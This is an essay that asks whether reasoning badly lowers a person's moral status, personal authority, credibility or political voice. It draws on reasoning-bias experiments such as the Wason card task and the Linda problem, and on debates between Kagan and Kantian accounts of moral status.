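# Does Irrationality Reduce an Agent's Moral or Epistemic Standing?

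## What do "irrational" and "standing" mean here?

Philosophers have long used the ability to reason to explain how people may treat one another. Aristotle called man a rational animal. Immanuel Kant held that every being able to set its own ends by reasoning has a dignity that others must respect. Plato, Locke and Mill argued that adults may govern children because children lack reason. Psychologists have found that ordinary adults also reason badly, and in predictable ways. Bad reasoning might therefore seem to lower a person's standing. Any loss depends on the kind of irrationality the person shows and the kind of standing at stake.

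A man at a roulette table has bet on red and lost six times running. He doubles his stake because he believes red is now due, though on a fair wheel the seventh spin has the same odds as the first. His belief is a form of the gambler's fallacy, the tendency to expect a random process to switch more often than it does. Real bettors seem to think this way too. The British magazine The Psychologist reports that, in betting records analysed by the researchers Xu and Harvey, gamblers on losing streaks moved to longer odds for their next bet, apparently expecting their luck to turn, which made another loss more likely.

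Suppose the man is wrong about the wheel. Does his pain matter less than other people's? May someone stop him from betting? Should anyone believe what he says about odds? Should his vote count?

### Four kinds of standing

"Standing" is an umbrella word for four things an agent can have, and each of the four questions concerns a different one.

The question about pain concerns moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that its interests give others reasons to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some reason to avoid for the animal's sake, regardless of the consequences for anyone else. Some philosophers think moral status comes in degrees. They call the highest degree full moral status and usually attribute it equally to all persons. Full moral status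 brings a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. On some accounts it also brings strong reasons to help the being and treat it fairly.

Whether anyone may stop the man from betting depends on his personal authority, the right to decide matters within his own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy without their consent and only in the belief that it will do them good. A brother who locks the man in the house until the casino closes is probably acting paternalistically, but a casino that bars him because he owes it money is not.

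Credibility, which philosophers also call epistemic standing, is the weight others should give to what someone says as evidence that it is true. In *Threats to epistemic agency in young people with unusual experiences and beliefs*, Houlders, Bortolotti and Broome (2021) discuss the closely related idea of epistemic agency, the capacity to produce and share knowledge competently and authoritatively. Finally, political voice is a share in decisions that bind everyone, and its most familiar form is a vote.

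An agent can have some kinds of standing without others. A foreign visitor has full moral status and runs her own life but has no vote. An oncologist knows more about the tumour than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have the operation.

The clearest case is a child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people typically grant a seven-year-old full moral status and also think it permissible to treat her paternalistically in some respects. Killing her is no less wrong than killing an adult, yet her parents may send her to bed. In most countries she may not vote, marry or buy alcohol, according to the encyclopedia's *Children's Rights*. Her credibility varies with the subject, since she knows little about mortgages but is the best available witness on where her stomach hurts.

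In *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), the philosopher Tamar Schapiro describes a father who asks his two-year-old which pyjamas she wants, but is ready to overrule her if she insists on thin ones on a cold night. The child's opinion has what Schapiro calls consultative rather than authoritative force, meaning that it is a proposal an adult must approve. If he did the same to his wife, she could fairly object that he was treating her like a child. Needing help does not explain the difference, since an injured adult may refuse life-saving treatment and an illiterate adult may decline reading lessons.

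Schapiro concludes that ordinary practice treats children as persons "but not full ones". On this account, children lack an equal say in matters that affect them and full responsibility for what they do, but they keep an equal right to have their basic interests protected. In the terms used above, what they lack is mostly personal authority. So although "not full ones" sounds like a denial that children have full moral status, much of the disagreement is about words.

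### Kinds of irrationality

"Irrational" is at least as broad a term. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip distinguish structural rationality, which is coherence among a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences, from substantive rationality, which is responding properly to the reasons one has. Their example of a substantive failure is a gambler who stakes his life savings on a horse race. There are strong reasons against doing that, but his beliefs, intentions and preferences may still be coherent. Some philosophers use "irrational" only for incoherence, so they would need another word for this gambler's mistake.

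Four more specific failings matter for questions of standing, and the man at the roulette table could have any of them.

**Incoherent beliefs or preferences.** He might accept that each spin is independent of the last and still believe that the run of losses has made red more likely. These beliefs cannot both be true, and an observer can see that without knowing which is mistaken. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine someone who thinks that all taxes are illegitimate and that income tax is legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief the person should drop, but agree that nobody can sensibly keep both. Preferences can also conflict. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with and less money. Not every inconsistency is a fault, though. An author may believe each claim in her book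 and also believe that the book contains an error. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but many philosophers would not call her irrational.

**Biased weighing of evidence.** The man might have no conflicting beliefs but take six losses as a sign that a win is coming. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a baseball follower who honestly overrates the evidence that the Orioles will win today. The belief goes beyond the evidence, but the follower does not notice this, so the belief does not conflict with the follower's own view of the evidence.

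**Weakness of will.** A gambler might know the odds, judge that he ought to go home, and stay anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) defines this as free, intentional action against one's own better judgment. On the philosopher Donald Davidson's more exact definition, a person is weak-willed when he does one thing intentionally while believing that he could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. Socrates denied that anyone ever does this, and in the twentieth century R. M. Hare agreed. Hare argued that a person who seems to do it either cannot help himself or does not really hold the judgment he professes. Against Hare, the encyclopedia cites an example that J. L. Austin had given earlier for a different purpose, in which a man at a college dinner takes two portions of ice cream, knowing that there is one for each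 person. He does so calmly, without being overpowered by anything. A weak-willed gambler may likewise be in control of himself, and what he says about roulette odds may still be highly reliable.

**Delusion.** He might be certain that the casino sends him private messages through the colours on the wheel, and explain away every losing bet. The glossary of the DSM, the American psychiatric manual, defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person holds firmly despite obvious proof to the contrary and despite what almost everyone else believes. It exempts beliefs that are ordinary in the person's culture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), philosophers and psychologists have raised problems with nearly every part of this definition. For example, a delusion can be true, as when a man with a delusion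 of jealousy does have an unfaithful wife. The manual's section on schizophrenia now describes delusions only as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. Many healthy people hold such beliefs, so there is no sharp border between delusion and ordinary stubbornness.

Ignorance is one of two other conditions that can look like irrationality from outside. In an example that Kiesewetter and Worsnip take from John Broome, Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does. Similarly, a man who bets on a rigged wheel with no way of knowing it is rigged lacks information, but his reasoning may be faultless.

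The other is having unusual values. A man may understand exactly how much an evening of roulette will cost him on average and still prefer it to anything else the money could buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with two people at a window. One tries to jump because he believes he will float gently to the ground, so he is mistaken about a fact. The other jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous, and if he is mistaken, he is mistaken about what matters. Weak paternalists would restrain only the first. Strong paternalists hold that a person's ends can also be irrational and that others may sometimes interfere with those too. So the line between unusual and irrational values is disputed, and whoever draws it has considerable power over people with unusual values.

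### Having a capacity and using it well

To say that someone "lacks reason" can mean that he reasons badly or that he cannot reason at all. Schapiro finds both ideas in the usual defence of adult authority over children. The first argument is that children make bad choices, and the second is that young children cannot yet make choices, good or bad, that are truly their own. The gambler also makes bad choices, so the first argument might apply to him as much as to a child, but the second would not, because his choices are his own.

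The word "capacity" has a similar double meaning, as Dean (2021) points out in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*. It can refer to a potential that a person has barely realized, as when a teacher says that a student has the capacity to become an excellent philosopher if she applies herself, or to a developed ability that a person regularly displays. Many moral philosophers hold that everyone deserves respect because everyone has a capacity for rational choice. Dean thinks the ambiguity makes this view look stronger than it is. Everyone may have the potential, but we usually respond to unrealized potential by encouraging it, and it is not obvious why this potential should ground nearly all of our duties to each other. A developed ability seems a stronger basis for those duties, but some people lack it. Dean still believes in a duty to respect all persons, or all but the most despicable,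 and looks for its basis elsewhere.

People who have developed the ability also fail to use it. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the set of rules a person has in mind, and performance, what the person actually produces. A speaker may reject a sentence with dozens of nested clauses because attention or memory gives out, even if the sentence obeys every rule of the speaker's grammar. Reasoning might work the same way. The gambler who gets the odds wrong at three in the morning after several drinks may still have sound competence if he calculates them correctly at breakfast. If he gets them wrong at breakfast too, his competence is probably flawed.

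### Local and general failure

Failures of rationality also differ in how much of a person's thinking they affect. The man who misjudges roulette may keep careful accounts, raise his children sensibly and give accurate directions. Houlders and colleagues stress that rationality comes in degrees and that a failure in one area may imply nothing about a person's rationality overall. They are concerned with the injustice done when a clinician hears a young patient describe voices or paranoid beliefs, concludes that the patient cannot tell imagination from reality, and then discounts what the patient says about everything else.

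This is a warning against a hasty inference, and it leaves open how far any given failure spreads. Some failures spread a long way. A person who believes that malevolent strangers are following him may give up his job and stop speaking to his family, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, though the false belief itself is quite specific. The gambler's trouble with probability is unlikely to affect his memory of where he parked the car, but someone would have to find out, case by case, whether it affects his judgment about things like insurance or medical risks.

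### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for lowering the gambler's standing is short:

1. Rationality grounds standing.
2. This agent is less rational than others.
3. So this agent has less standing than others.

Premise 1 combines four premises, one for each kind of standing, and they are not equally plausible. Credibility is fairly directly linked to good reasoning, because a person who reasons badly about a subject will tend to be wrong about it. It is much less clear whether how well a person reasons affects how much their pain matters, and theories of moral status disagree about this. Anyone who asserts the premise also has to say whether "rationality" means the potential to reason, the developed ability to reason, or day-to-day performance.

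Premise 2 can be false because the agent is ignorant or has unusual values, or because the agent's error is a lapse or a local one. Sometimes the supposed error may not be an error. In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy*, Dorst (2024) argues that we should expect the fallacy from rational people who are unsure how a process works. Dorst imagines an observer who considers three hypotheses about a sequence with two possible outcomes: that it tends to switch, that it is steady like a fair coin, and that it tends to repeat. She gives them probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. She then sees ten outcomes that look random, the last two of them the same, and updates by the standard rules of probability. In simulations, her probabilities move on average to about 20%, 70% and 9%. She rules out repetition faster because random data look more like the output of a switching process than of a repeating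 one. If the three hypotheses put the chance of a switch on the next turn at 70%, 50% and 30%, her overall probability of a switch is about 52%, so she leans toward a switch without having made a mistake.

The defence covers only part of the gambler's behaviour. It applies only if the gambler is really uncertain about the process, which a regular at a well-run casino should not be, and a lean of two percentage points is much weaker than the conviction that red is due. Experimenters also disagree about which tasks produce the fallacy. Xiang, Dorst and Gershman (2025), in *On the Robustness and Provenance of the Gambler's Fallacy*, found it when people predicted the next outcome but not when they estimated its probability. Van den Berg, Doroc and colleagues (2026), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the same data and found strong evidence of the fallacy in both tasks.

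Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that more rationality brings more standing. Philosophers call this the scalar view of moral status. On the rival threshold view, everyone who has enough of the relevant capacity has the same status, however well or badly they use it. A driving licence works this way, because it requires the ability to drive, but a superb driver holds the same licence as someone who only just passed the test.

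The argument can also shift from one kind of standing to another. The man's record at the table is a good reason to ignore his betting tips. But to justify barring him from the casino for his own good, or taking away his vote, someone would need a version of premise 1 about personal authority or political voice, which his bad tips do not establish.

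## How badly do people reason?

Premise 2 is a factual claim, and psychologists have collected evidence on it since the 1960s. Most of the evidence comes from short puzzles that have one correct answer and that healthy, educated adults usually get wrong. Researchers have mostly studied these puzzles one at a time, but Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021), in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, gave versions of several famous ones to the same 2,643 school students in Luxembourg, aged 16 to 18. They changed some of the wording to suit teenagers, so the study is not an exact replication.

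### Four puzzles

Peter Wason's card task tests logical reasoning. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states a rule: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must say which cards they would have to turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. The 4 doesn't need to be turned over, since the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Of the first 128 students Wason tested, five got it right. Nearly half chose A and 4, and a third chose A alone.

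Other psychologists have found the same thing many times. Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, combined 228 experiments and compared how often people gave each of four standard answers. Among people who gave one of these answers, 19% were right when the rule was abstract, 29% when it concerned everyday things such as destinations and means of transport, and 64% when it was about what people may or must do. Including people who gave some other answer would lower all three figures. In Luxembourg, 14% of the students solved the abstract version.

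In the best-known test of reasoning about what people may do, the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. There are four people in a bar: one has a beer, one has a cola, one is 16 and one is 22. Most people see that they should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. Sullivan-Bissett (2025), in *Irrationality*, reports that 75% of the college students tested by Richard Griggs and James Cox got this right, compared with 25% for the original task. That 25% is surprisingly high. In another experiment by the same two psychologists, 3% of 144 students solved the abstract task and 60% solved the drinking version, according to InThinking's revision guide *Cox and Griggs (1982)*. The gap is large in both experiments, but the tasks differ in more than their subject. The bar task asks people to find rule-breakers, while the task with letters and numbers asks them to find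 out whether a rule is true. Someone could be good at finding rule-breakers without understanding "if" statements in general.

The usual answer to the abstract task may also be less foolish than it looks. Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of why people give it. One holds that people look for the most informative evidence, as they would in ordinary life. To test whether all ravens are black, it makes sense to look at ravens, and perhaps at black things, but not to inspect everything that isn't black. This defence is weaker when the experimenter says the rule applies only to the four cards on the table, because then only A and 7 can refute it.

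In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's Linda problem, from 1983, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants then judged whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and a 90% chance that she is a feminist if she is a bank teller, the chance of both is 4.5%. Yet 85% of the original participants thought the combination more probable. Among students in Luxembourg, who had to rank three statements, 16% answered correctly.

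Tversky and Kahneman also asked people about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15. Which would have more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys? The answer is the small hospital, because small samples tend to stray further from the average. If boys and girls are equally likely, it will have about 55 such days and the large one about 25. Most participants said the numbers would be about the same. Bruckmaier and colleagues cite later success rates ranging from 0% to 85%, in studies that differed in the numbers they used, the order of the answers and the participants. Only 10% of their own students solved the puzzle.

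The last puzzle concerns base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. Suppose 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, but it also gives a positive result for 10% of the women who do not have cancer. A woman who tests positive has about a 7.5% chance of having cancer, which is far lower than most people expect, including doctors. In Luxembourg, about 880 students tried a similar problem about HIV testing, with a tree diagram to help them, and 2% solved it.

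Tversky and Kahneman took such errors to be systematic. They thought people rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, that lead many of them to the same wrong answer. One heuristic is to judge how probable something is by how representative it seems. Linda sounds more like a feminist bank teller than like a bank teller, so the combination seems more probable. A 60% share of boys among newborns looks equally close to half in a small hospital and a large one, so people ignore the hospital's size.

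### Does the format cause the errors?

In the 1990s the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer started a countermovement. He argued that rules of thumb usually work well in the environments where people use them, and that experimenters cause many of the errors by presenting information in an unnatural form, such as percentages. Percentages are a recent invention, whereas people have always learned about risks by counting cases.

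The cancer problem is much easier in this form. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer. The information is the same, but the reader can now see that most of the positive results come from healthy women. Linda's case becomes easier too if people imagine 200 women who fit her description and ask how many are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. In another experiment that Bruckmaier and colleagues cite, asking people to estimate probabilities instead of ranking the statements cut the error rate from 78% to 42%.

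So some of the failures depend on the format, and meta-analyses confirm that frequencies help, though not always by much. When the Luxembourg students got the HIV problem in frequencies, only 10% or 11% solved it, though that was about five times as many as with percentages. Errors that depend on the format can still do harm, because patients and doctors often get their information as percentages. Bruckmaier and colleagues cite studies in which most AIDS counsellors wrongly believed that a positive HIV test made infection certain.

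### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen thought that no experiment could show that ordinary adults are irrational. *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (Cohen 2008, first published in 1981) begins with the paradox that psychologists say their students make serious, systematic errors in reasoning, yet enough of those students go on to run the complicated institutions of modern society.

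Cohen's solution relies on the distinction between competence and performance. To call an answer wrong, a psychologist needs a standard of good reasoning. Cohen held that this standard must come from ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are sound, once someone has worked them into a consistent system. But those intuitions are also the best evidence of people's reasoning competence, just as a speaker's intuitions about sentences are evidence of the grammar in the speaker's head. If the standard and the competence come from the same intuitions, the competence cannot fall short of the standard. People who fail the card task must have misunderstood it, lost concentration or fallen for a trick, so their errors are in performance.

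One problem for Cohen is that people sometimes stand by their mistakes after thinking about them. When Wason got some participants to turn over the 7, they found an A on the back but still insisted that there had been no need to turn it over. If considered intuitions can include errors like this, Cohen must either accept the errors as good reasoning or find the standard somewhere else. For probability, betting seems to provide another standard. Suppose one ticket pays out if Linda is a bank teller, and another pays the same amount if she is a feminist bank teller. Anyone who pays more for the second ticket is making a bad deal, whatever their intuitions, because it can never win unless the first wins too. Kahneman complained that people who defended human rationality as Cohen did recognised only two kinds of error, pardonable ones by experimental subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists.

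Cohen may still be right that many people have abilities that the experiments fail to bring out. Levy (2026), in *What should educators do about bad beliefs?*, cites research in which about 10% of people solved the card task alone but 70% solved it in groups. If the groups had five members, only about 41% would have contained someone who could solve it alone. So discussion probably did more than spread an answer that one member had already found. People seem to be better at judging each other's arguments than at finding the answer themselves, at least when they start out disagreeing.

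### Are strange beliefs a sign of bad reasoning?

People's answers to opinion polls, like their answers to puzzles, give a reason to think they are irrational. Many say that global warming is a myth or that vaccines cause autism. Levy calls these bad beliefs, meaning beliefs that contradict the overwhelming weight of evidence and are held by people well placed to know this. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people scrutinize evidence less when it supports conclusions they like. Levy thinks that most bad believers are instead reasoning sensibly in a polluted information environment.

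The argument starts from the fact that everyone depends on what others tell them. Nobody can personally check the evidence for climate change, and even climate scientists rely on colleagues in other specialities. It is therefore rational to trust people who seem competent and well disposed towards you, and experiments suggest that children and adults do this. Committed partisans think their own party's leaders are competent and well disposed towards them. If those leaders are wrong about the climate, their followers will be wrong too, even though the followers formed their belief in much the same way as people who trust the scientists.

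Levy uses this to question the experiments on motivated reasoning. Suppose two people read a health agency's report that a vaccine is safe. One thinks the agency would have reported any danger, while the other thinks it would have called the vaccine safe whatever it found. By the standard rules of probability, the report should reassure the first person and leave the second as worried as before. An experimenter who ignores this difference in trust could mistake the second person's response for bias.

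Some people also report beliefs that they do not hold. Levy and colleagues asked 1,044 Australians about six conspiracy theories from earlier research and one they had made up, that Canada's armed forces were developing an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed an average of about four of the other six, while people who rejected it averaged 0.5. Of the raccoon endorsers, 56% said both that coronavirus does not exist and that the government is covering up its spread by 5G networks, compared with fewer than 2% of the others. In *When Should we Argue?*, Levy attributes much of this to trolling, though careless answering could also explain some of it. In another study that Levy describes, 8% of respondents said that they had used bleach or other cleaning products against COVID. After the researchers removed inattentive and insincere respondents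 and followed up with the remaining twelve, only one, who also claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds, still claimed to have swallowed or gargled any of these products on purpose.

The evidence of insincerity is strongest for the most bizarre theories. It explains less about climate scepticism, because many sceptics clearly are sincere. For them, Levy has to rely on the argument about trust, and admits that the issue is still highly controversial because researchers have no decisive way to tell motivated reasoning from rational updating. Levy argues that distrust of the authorities is often reasonable, for example among groups that doctors have neglected or experimented on unethically. When a believer's trust in a source is also reasonable, they are more like the man at the rigged wheel, misinformed but not irrational. But a person who keeps trusting a source after seeing it repeatedly proved wrong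 is making a mistake of their own.

### Are some people worse reasoners than others?

People differ in how well they reason. If everyone made the same errors, no one would be less rational than anyone else, and premise 2 would fail. *The role of personality, authoritarianism and cognition*, a British study of voters in the 2016 referendum, found that about 70% of participants under 35 solved a social version of the card task. Among those aged 55 and over, 58% of Remain voters and 33% of Leave voters did. The study cannot show whether age itself made the difference, since older people also had a different education.

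Some people seem to be consistently better at reasoning problems than others. In two studies, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) between performance on different tasks, including the card task and problems in statistics. They were testing the idea that errors are momentary lapses, in which case someone who failed one task would be no more likely than anyone else to fail another.

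The results from Luxembourg are harder to reconcile with this. Bruckmaier and colleagues calculated how far the puzzles measured a single ability, on a scale where 1 would be ideal. The original versions scored −0.01, as would be expected if the few correct answers were random. One reason may be that the puzzles were too hard, since lucky guesses can make up a large share of the correct answers when so few students succeed. A single question per puzzle is also a crude test. For the simplified versions, the figure rose to 0.30 and students who were good at mathematics tended to do better, but this is still weak evidence of a general ability.

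Intelligence is also only a modest guide to how well people reason. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts its correlation with many reasoning tasks at about 0.20 to 0.35, so it accounts for roughly 4% to 12% of the differences between people on those tasks. It matters even less for some biases. Stanovich et al. (2013) found that intelligence had very little to do with myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when producing or weighing arguments.

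With correlations this low, one error is weak evidence of how a person will do elsewhere. Suppose half of all people fail each of two tasks, and the correlation between the tasks is 0.3. Someone who fails one has a 65% chance of failing the other, compared with 35% for someone who passes. That is a real difference, but predicting a second failure from the first would still be wrong about a third of the time.

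Psychologists study these puzzles because people find them hard, so someone who failed all four might still reason well about most things. Optical illusions likewise fool almost everyone without showing that people have poor eyesight. Cohen cites the observation that people could not drive a car unless they could judge uncertainties fairly accurately.

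## Does a being's interest count for less if it reasons badly?

Suppose the man at the roulette table has a toothache, and that he has failed the card task, the Linda problem and every other test of reasoning that psychologists have given him. Whether his poor reasoning makes his toothache less important depends on what gives a being moral status.

### What gives a being moral status?

On one view, a being's interests count because it is sentient, meaning it can feel pleasure and pain. Jeremy Bentham thought we should ask whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason. Peter Singer, the best-known modern defender of this approach, holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl, 2020) explains that Singer thinks only a pain's intensity and duration determine how bad it is. So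 a toothache of the same intensity and duration matters equally whether the gambler, a statistician or a dog has it.

Kant based moral status on autonomy, the ability to set one's own ends by reasoning. He thought that people may use beings without it merely as means. He condemned cruelty to animals, but only because he thought it would make people crueller to one another. Lloyd (2021) replies in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities* that torturing an animal for no reason would be very wrong even if it left the torturer's character unchanged. Warren Quinn's more recent version of Kant's view avoids this objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn claims only that the capacity to will is enough for rights of respect, so animals could still have some moral status for another reason.

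Philosophers have also proposed other sophisticated capacities. Jeff McMahan discusses self-awareness as a basis for the highest moral status, and holds that all sentient beings have at least some moral status. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that the capacity to care about something, not merely to want it, is enough for full moral status. On her account, a woman with dementia who can no longer manage her bank account but still cares how her daughter is doing has the same status as anyone else. Andreas Mogensen told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that autonomy might be enough even in an AI system with no capacity for welfare, though he suspects that autonomy requires consciousness.

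These accounts differ on dogs and babies, but the gambler meets all their conditions. He feels pain, sets his own goals, is self-aware and cares about things. His poor reasoning could lower his moral status only on the scalar view.

The Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan defends a view of this kind in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*. He argues that the features that give a being moral status, such as its ability to think, feel and act, come in degrees, and that unless something prevents it, we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more. On this view, people count for more than dogs, and dogs for more than fish. Kagan recognizes that, by the same argument, some ordinary adults might count for slightly more than others, and he offers two replies. The differences between adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we may be able to ignore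 them. Also, a morality that real people could apply would probably have only about half a dozen levels of status, with all ordinary adults on the same one.

### Three claims about reasoning and interests

Someone who says that better reasoners matter more could mean three different things.

People who say that a poor reasoner's interests count for less might mean that reasoning ability changes which interests a being has. A student who dies loses the degree she was planning to finish, whereas a mouse has no such plans. A toothache can stop a person from working or enjoying a conversation, so McMahan says that pain has a higher opportunity cost for people than for animals. But poor understanding can also make an experience worse. A patient who cannot grasp that an injection will be over in a second may be far more frightened than one who can. None of this affects moral status, since equal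 interests still count equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring that one being has a higher status than another just because there is a stronger reason to save it.

Or they might mean that reasoning ability changes which protections a being gets. James Rachels thought that different characteristics matter for different kinds of treatment, so the ability to feel pain is a reason not to torture a being and autonomy is a reason not to coerce it. Rights against killing might depend on mental capacities too. Lloyd observes that many people would refuse to kill one healthy human for organs that could save five others, but would accept killing one rabbit to save five rabbits. They can still believe that a rabbit's pain is as bad as an equal human pain.

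Finally, they might mean that the same interest has more weight when a better reasoner has it. This is the claim that would make the gambler's toothache matter less than an equal toothache in someone who understands probability. Brouwer and van der Deijl report that Kagan is inclined to think it better to help a person than an animal when both have the same amount of welfare at stake.

### An example with numbers

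Anna is an engineer with plans for the next thirty years. She and her dog each have an infected tooth. Without treatment, each will suffer 10 units of pain, not counting anything the pain stops them from doing. If the infection killed them, Anna would lose 1,000 units of future welfare and the dog would lose 50.

If equal interests count equally, Anna has no better claim than the dog to the only dose of painkiller. But if someone can save only one of them, there is 20 times as much reason to save Anna, because she would lose 20 times as much.

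Anna could have stronger protection than the dog even if all these figures stayed the same. Lloyd describes a rule that forbids hurting a being unless the benefit is at least some multiple of the harm, with a larger multiple for beings of higher status. If the multiple is 50 for Anna and 10 for the dog, inflicting 10 units of pain on Anna would require a benefit of at least 500 units, and inflicting the same pain on the dog would require at least 100, even though the dog's pain would be as bad as hers.

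Now suppose that status also affects how much a being's interests count, and that Anna's status is 1 and the dog's is 0.2. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, a post from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, uses the term "status-adjusted welfare" for a being's welfare multiplied by its status.

| | Anna | Dog | Dog, adjusted for status |
|---|---|---|---|
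| Pain from the tooth | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Loss from death | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |

Anna should now get the painkiller, since her pain counts five times as much as the dog's. The reason to save her life is also 100 times as strong as the reason to save the dog's, up from 20 times.

### Does Kagan count the same difference twice?

The objection to Kagan concerns where a number like 0.2 comes from. He thinks a being's status depends partly on its capacity for welfare. Suppose the dog's status is low because a dog's life has room for fewer good things than a human life. That fact has already reduced the dog's loss from 1,000 to 50, and multiplying by 0.2 reduces it again, to 10. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* makes the general point that once we have counted a richer life as more valuable, it is unclear why it should gain further value for being richer. The discount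 is even odder for the toothache, since having a less varied life than Anna's wouldn't make the dog's tooth hurt any less.

Kagan's best reply is that status depends on the mental capacities themselves, which also make a richer life possible. One fact can matter in two ways without being counted twice. Drunkenness, for example, makes a driver both more likely to crash and more to blame for crashing. Kagan can also point to agency, the other source of status in his theory. Ouyang (2024) explains in *Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* that agency matters because a being with preferences about how its life should go has a will that merits respect.

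This answers the charge of double counting, but Kagan still has to explain why a more developed will should make a toothache matter more. Anna's will is a reason to ask for her consent before pulling out the tooth, but it is not obviously an extra reason to stop the pain. Lloyd likewise finds it more plausible that autonomy is a basis for rights than that it affects how bad a harm is. Brouwer and van der Deijl also question whether agency is separate from sentience. If a desire is just a disposition to bring something about, a thermostat seems to have one. If a desire has to include the experience of wanting, only sentient beings have the kind of agency that matters.

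Kagan might say that our reactions to cases support hierarchy even without an explanation. Many people would treat a person's toothache before a mouse's. But Lloyd suspects they are assuming that the toothache would spoil more for the person. To remove that assumption, Lloyd imagines a person and a dog who each stub a toe while doing nothing much. Their pains are equal and brief, and both forget them at once. Neither pain seems more important to Lloyd. Kagan at first agreed, but later leaned towards thinking that the person's pain counts for more, though less strongly than in the toothache case. A defender of hierarchy could say that status affects only more serious harms, but would then have to explain why.

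Crummett (2021), in *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, sets out Kagan's main argument, which is about distribution. Many people think it is bad when some are much worse off than others, and mice are much worse off than people. If mice had the same status as people, this gap would be a grave moral problem, and we might have to leave expensive cheeses out for them. Kagan finds that absurd and concludes that mice have a lower status.

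Crummett replies with a case from fantasy fiction, in which elves have roughly the same mental capacities as humans but live many times longer. If Kagan's reasoning is sound, an elf could argue that humans must have a lower status, since otherwise elves would have to favour human interests heavily to make up for humans' shorter lives. Neither conclusion seems right. Crummett thinks that people mind inequality less when nature causes it than when other people do. If they are right to do so, the gap between people and mice may be harmless even if both have the same status. If they are wrong, Kagan should not trust the feeling that the gap is harmless. Ouyang also distrusts this feeling, because an emperor of ancient China would have thought it absurd to give most of his wealth to his subjects, and humans have even more power over animals than emperors had over people. A self-serving intuition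 can still be correct, but it is a weak basis for the main argument for hierarchy.

### Why a mistake does not lower Kantian status

Kantian accounts base moral status on the capacity to reason, however well or badly a person uses it. *The problem of the Kantian line*, a paper about which beings count as persons in Kant's ethics, describes this capacity as mainly the ability to set ends reflectively and to govern oneself by reason. On Christine Korsgaard's interpretation, it is the ability to examine the grounds for a belief or choice, decide whether they are good, and act accordingly.

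The gambler does all of this. He wants to win his money back, considers going home, decides that a bigger bet on red is a better plan, and makes the bet. He has judged the grounds wrongly, but even that requires the ability to judge them.

Responsibility gives Kantians another reason to base moral status on the capacity to reason rather than on how well someone reasons. In Kant's ethics, the beings with this status are also the ones that have moral duties. When the gambler loses the rent money, his wife can blame him because he was able to reason better. If the mistake had taken away his status as a rational being, it would also have excused him. Status based on performance would also be unstable, since he might lose it when drunk and regain it when sober. Whether a better-developed capacity should bring a higher status is a separate question.

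### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Basing status on the capacity to reason protects people who reason badly, but not people who cannot reason at all. A newborn baby cannot set goals and reflect on them, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will. Yet most people think that babies and people with these disabilities have full moral status and that most animals do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no existing theory fully accounts for this combination of beliefs. Basing status on sentience would include babies and people with these disabilities, but it would also include dogs. John Rawls took it as obvious that we have duties to all human beings, however severe their disabilities. He wrote that if nobody could extend his theory of justice to cover these cases, we might have to reject the theory.

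Two Kantians, Allen Wood and Onora O'Neill, suggest that we should respect fragments of rational nature and the conditions it depends on, as well as fully rational beings. *The problem of the Kantian line* objects that oxygen is one of those conditions, and nobody has a duty to respect oxygen. If Wood and O'Neill dropped the conditions and kept the fragments, their proposal would again put babies and animals on the same level, because many animals have fragments of rationality too.

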